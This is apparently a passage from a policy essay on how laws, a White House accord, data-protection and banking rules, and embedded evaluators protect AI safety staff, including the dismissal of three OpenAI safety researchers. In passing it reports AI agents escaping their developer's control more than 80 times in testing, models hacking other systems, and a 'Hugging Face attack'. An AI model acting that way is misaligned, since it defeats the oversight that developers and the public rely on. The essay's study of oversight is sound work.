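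Critics think the law covers too few people. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who is eligible. Safety executives are fairly well placed because the final text covers people with their duties, but an engineer who trains models and notices that monitoring is missing may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. To address opponents' concerns, the bill's supporters also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

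New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has no whistleblower section, so employees depend on the state's labour law. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that replaced much of the bill with language modelled on California's law. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and sets up an oversight office in the department that regulates the state's banks.

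### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an agreement with President Trump. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes four commitments centred on internal controls and independent audits. Companies are to give their oversight staff enough power to keep models from hacking into other systems, and an independent board-level committee is to review progress reports on the controls. Nobody announced a way to enforce the commitments. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and expected the companies to police each other. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he was also considering a ten-person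 board to police AI safety.

The accord originally had no dates. In early December the companies agreed to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, all by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are still voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

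A company could therefore meet every deadline by putting existing staff in a new team, signing a contract with an auditor and booking a meeting. OpenAI and Anthropic have had safety teams for years, so the first deadline should change little there. The accord may still help a safety executive whose team is understaffed, because the chief executive has now publicly promised the president to empower that team.

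| | Responsibility | Resources | Board access | Retaliation | If a company fails to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | An executive outside research monitors the risks, in the arrangement presumed adequate | Staff, money, information and computing power | A board committee or similar body oversees the risks | Its absence is a sign of good culture | Signing is voluntary; fines are possible under the AI Act |
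| SB 53 | The company describes its own governance | No requirement | Officers and directors see internal reports every quarter | Forbidden for protected warnings by safety employees | Fines of up to $1 million per violation; employees can sue |
| RAISE Act | The company describes its own governance | No requirement | No requirement | General labour law only | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
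| White House accord | An internal team | "Sufficient" power for oversight staff | A board committee aims to meet by January 31, 2027 | No published commitment | No penalty |

### California's next proposals

None of the changes that California proposed in November 2026 is law yet. A report commissioned by Governor Newsom recommends that the state set baseline standards itself, require independent testing from training to deployment, and be able to order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Two related bills became law in September, one on organisations that verify AI safety and one on a registry of AI auditors.

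On December 7, California lawmakers introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, one of their bills for 2027. It would require developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide computing power between safety research and building more capable models, and to have independent evaluators verify the figures. It would also let the state's emergency services office limit the deployment of frontier models, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. Lawmakers also want to place independent auditors inside the companies, as PYMNTS reported in *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026).

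These bills would help a safety executive more than SB 53 does. A head of safety who was refused chips could point to a published figure, and one who lost an argument over a launch could appeal to an office with the power to limit the launch. But the legislature doesn't begin its main work until January 4, and a new governor, Xavier Becerra, will decide whether to sign. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* reports that a bipartisan draft in Congress, which nobody had formally introduced, would override state laws on developing AI models for three years.

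In November 2026 California used older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance to sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company broke its own internal policies, misled the public about its safeguards, and admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If courts accept such arguments, the company's lawyers may support a safety executive who says "we told the public we would do this." They may also advise everybody to put fewer warnings in writing.

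### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside group OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. Wang was a program manager on the safety team. They were staff rather than executives, but their case is the closest recent example of what happens to people working on AI safety who fall out with their company.

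OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. It described a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific violations (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). The company also said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

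The researchers gave a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that he was dismissed over how he had communicated with METR, and replied that "talking to METR was my job". Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believed the company had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, they denied leaking concerns about the Astra model to The Information and said current employees were now afraid to speak up.

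Both accounts could be partly true. Safety researchers can break an information rule, and a company can enforce it more strictly against people it finds inconvenient. It would help to know whether OpenAI had dismissed other staff for similar breaches, and whether anyone had warned these three beforehand. OpenAI may have good reasons to keep personnel matters private, but without an explanation the remaining staff have to guess which conversations could get them fired.

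Korbak also said that the head of safety was present when he learned in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him. A senior safety post evidently doesn't guarantee protection for the people under it.

SB 53 might not have helped Korbak either, because it does not protect disclosures to an outside evaluator, even one the company invited in. He would have had a better claim if he had raised the same concern with a superior and could show that doing so contributed to his dismissal. The American nuclear industry's rule against retaliation likewise covers warnings to the employer or the government.

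### An officer whom the company may not punish for doing the job

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation comes closer to what Korbak asked for. It requires public bodies, and companies that handle sensitive data or monitor people on a large scale, to appoint a data protection officer. The employer may not tell the officer how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management and is entitled to the necessary resources.

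A data protection officer can have other duties, but not conflicting ones. In a 2023 case about the German firm X-FAB Dresden, the EU's Court of Justice held that a conflict exists if the officer also decides why and how the organisation processes personal data. An equivalent rule for AI would stop a company's head of research from also being its safety officer.

These protections have two large gaps. First, data protection officers advise and monitor but have no veto. EU guidance recommends that a company record its reasons for not following an officer's advice, which creates useful evidence for later but doesn't stop the company from going ahead. Second, the law prohibits dismissing officers only for performing their tasks. A company can still cite a reorganisation or a breach of policy, and the dispute is then about the real reason for the dismissal. Germany closes much of this second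 gap by allowing dismissal only for serious cause where the post is compulsory. The Court of Justice accepted this stricter rule in 2022, provided that it doesn't protect officers who can't do the job.

If the three had held posts protected by a rule like Germany's and had sued, OpenAI would have had to give a court evidence of serious cause, though they might still have lost their jobs.

### Making senior managers answer personally

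Britain's Senior Managers Regime applies to the people above a bank's risk officer as well as to the officer. Since 2016 a bank has needed regulators' approval before appointing its chief executive, chief risk officer and certain other senior managers. Each has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban that manager if they show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Making a reckless decision that causes a bank to fail is a separate criminal offence, with a maximum sentence of seven years.

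In the regime's first well-known case, in 2018, regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower who had written an anonymous letter criticising a senior recruit. Staley kept the job, but other chief executives learned that regulators could fine them personally for going after a critic. No current AI law clearly provides for such fines.

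A second case shows that executives can be fined personally for not checking enough. In 2018 a botched computer migration at TSB locked many customers out of their accounts. Five years later a regulator fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's chief information officer at the time of the migration, £81,620, partly because he had not obtained enough assurance that the main supplier was ready. An AI safety executive who accepted the builders' word that a monitoring system worked would be in a similar position.

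### Does liability produce paperwork and drive good people away?

An executive who may have to prove that they took reasonable steps will want to document them. Keeping records can then become the main work, with extra meetings held to produce them, while the testing stays the same. The British government proposed in 2025 to halve the regime's burden, so complaints about paperwork have reached officials who can act on them.

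Some evidence points the other way. When the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, evaluated the regime in 2020, about 95% of the firms that answered said it was improving individual behaviour. But firms have reason to give their regulator favourable answers, and the survey didn't measure losses or misconduct.

The worry that liability will deter candidates is more serious for AI, because few people have the skills for the job. If a candidate sees a 1% chance each year of an undeserved penalty that would end their career, the chance over five years is about 4.9% (1 − 0.99⁵). Candidates with many other offers have the most reason to turn the job down, so harsh liability could leave companies with the weaker ones. It could also attract people who are good at protecting themselves.

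The effect of personal liability depends on what the executive is liable for. Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, was convicted in 2022 for concealing a data breach, not for failing to prevent it. An honest candidate can be confident of avoiding that kind of liability. The most defensible rule would make a safety executive liable only for false or incomplete statements, and the chief executive liable for overruling a documented objection without good reason. Liability would then fall mainly on the person with the power to launch, who would also have a selfish reason to take objections seriously.

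### Outsiders with a desk in the building

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would get access similar to an employee's. The company compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. OpenAI followed in November with four embedded assessors, including METR.

Outside evaluators can publish criticism that the company dislikes and keep their jobs, which an employee usually can't do. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, and OpenAI's assessors publish independently. These evaluators don't depend on the company for promotion, and METR can compare the practices of two competitors. They also help a safety executive, because a chief executive can't as easily dismiss an internal warning as one nervous employee's opinion if outsiders have seen the same logs.

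The evaluators' main limits are that they can't stop anything and have access only because the companies chose to give it. Anthropic can also require narrow redactions. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed, and its assessors work within an agreed scope. A report published two months after a launch can influence only the next one. The three dismissed researchers feared that OpenAI would end its work with METR or restrict it. OpenAI did not end the work, and gave METR an embedded role about five weeks later, but whether it restricted the work is harder to judge from outside.

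Bank examiners are in a stronger position than AI evaluators because they work for a regulator that can penalise the bank, but even that may not be enough. Carmen Segarra, an examiner whom the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had placed at Goldman Sachs, sued the New York Fed after it dismissed her in 2012. She alleged that her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding about Goldman's conflict-of-interest policy. The New York Fed denied this, and a judge dismissed the suit on legal grounds. An internal review in 2009 had already found that the New York Fed's supervisors deferred too much to banks. METR's staff could similarly come to depend on the companies that host them. Mandatory audits would not remove that danger, and lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls, according to *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026).

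### What would show that the law changes decisions

Research on corporate fraud suggests that a ban on retaliation may do little by itself to get employees to speak up. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees did not come forward more often after a 2002 law strengthened their protection. But they exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money that the government recovers, and only 14% elsewhere. Health care differs from other industries in more than its rewards, though, and an ignored AI hazard usually involves no stolen money to share.

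SB 53 requires the attorney general to publish anonymised information every year from 2027 about reports made by safety employees. The number of reports will be hard to interpret by itself, because a low number could mean that there were few problems or that staff were afraid to report them.

Counting both objections and the plans changed in response would be more useful, and would also test OpenAI's advisory group. Suppose safety staff at a company make 10 written objections a year and the company changes its plan after two of them. After a new law, they make 30 and the company changes its plan after six. The success rate is still 20%, but three times as many plans have changed because people who used to keep quiet now object. Someone looking only at the rate would wrongly conclude that the law had done nothing. If objections tripled but still only two plans changed, the law would have done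 little except add paperwork.

Researchers could also test whether the law strengthens a safety executive's objection by comparing places with different rules. If an executive objects to a model and the company delays it in Europe, where the EU can impose a fine, but releases it on time in the United States, the law is probably the reason for the delay. Researchers would have to rule out other European rules, such as those on privacy and competition, which have delayed AI products before. The most persuasive evidence would again be a dated objection followed by a changed plan, but the objection would also have to cite a legal duty.
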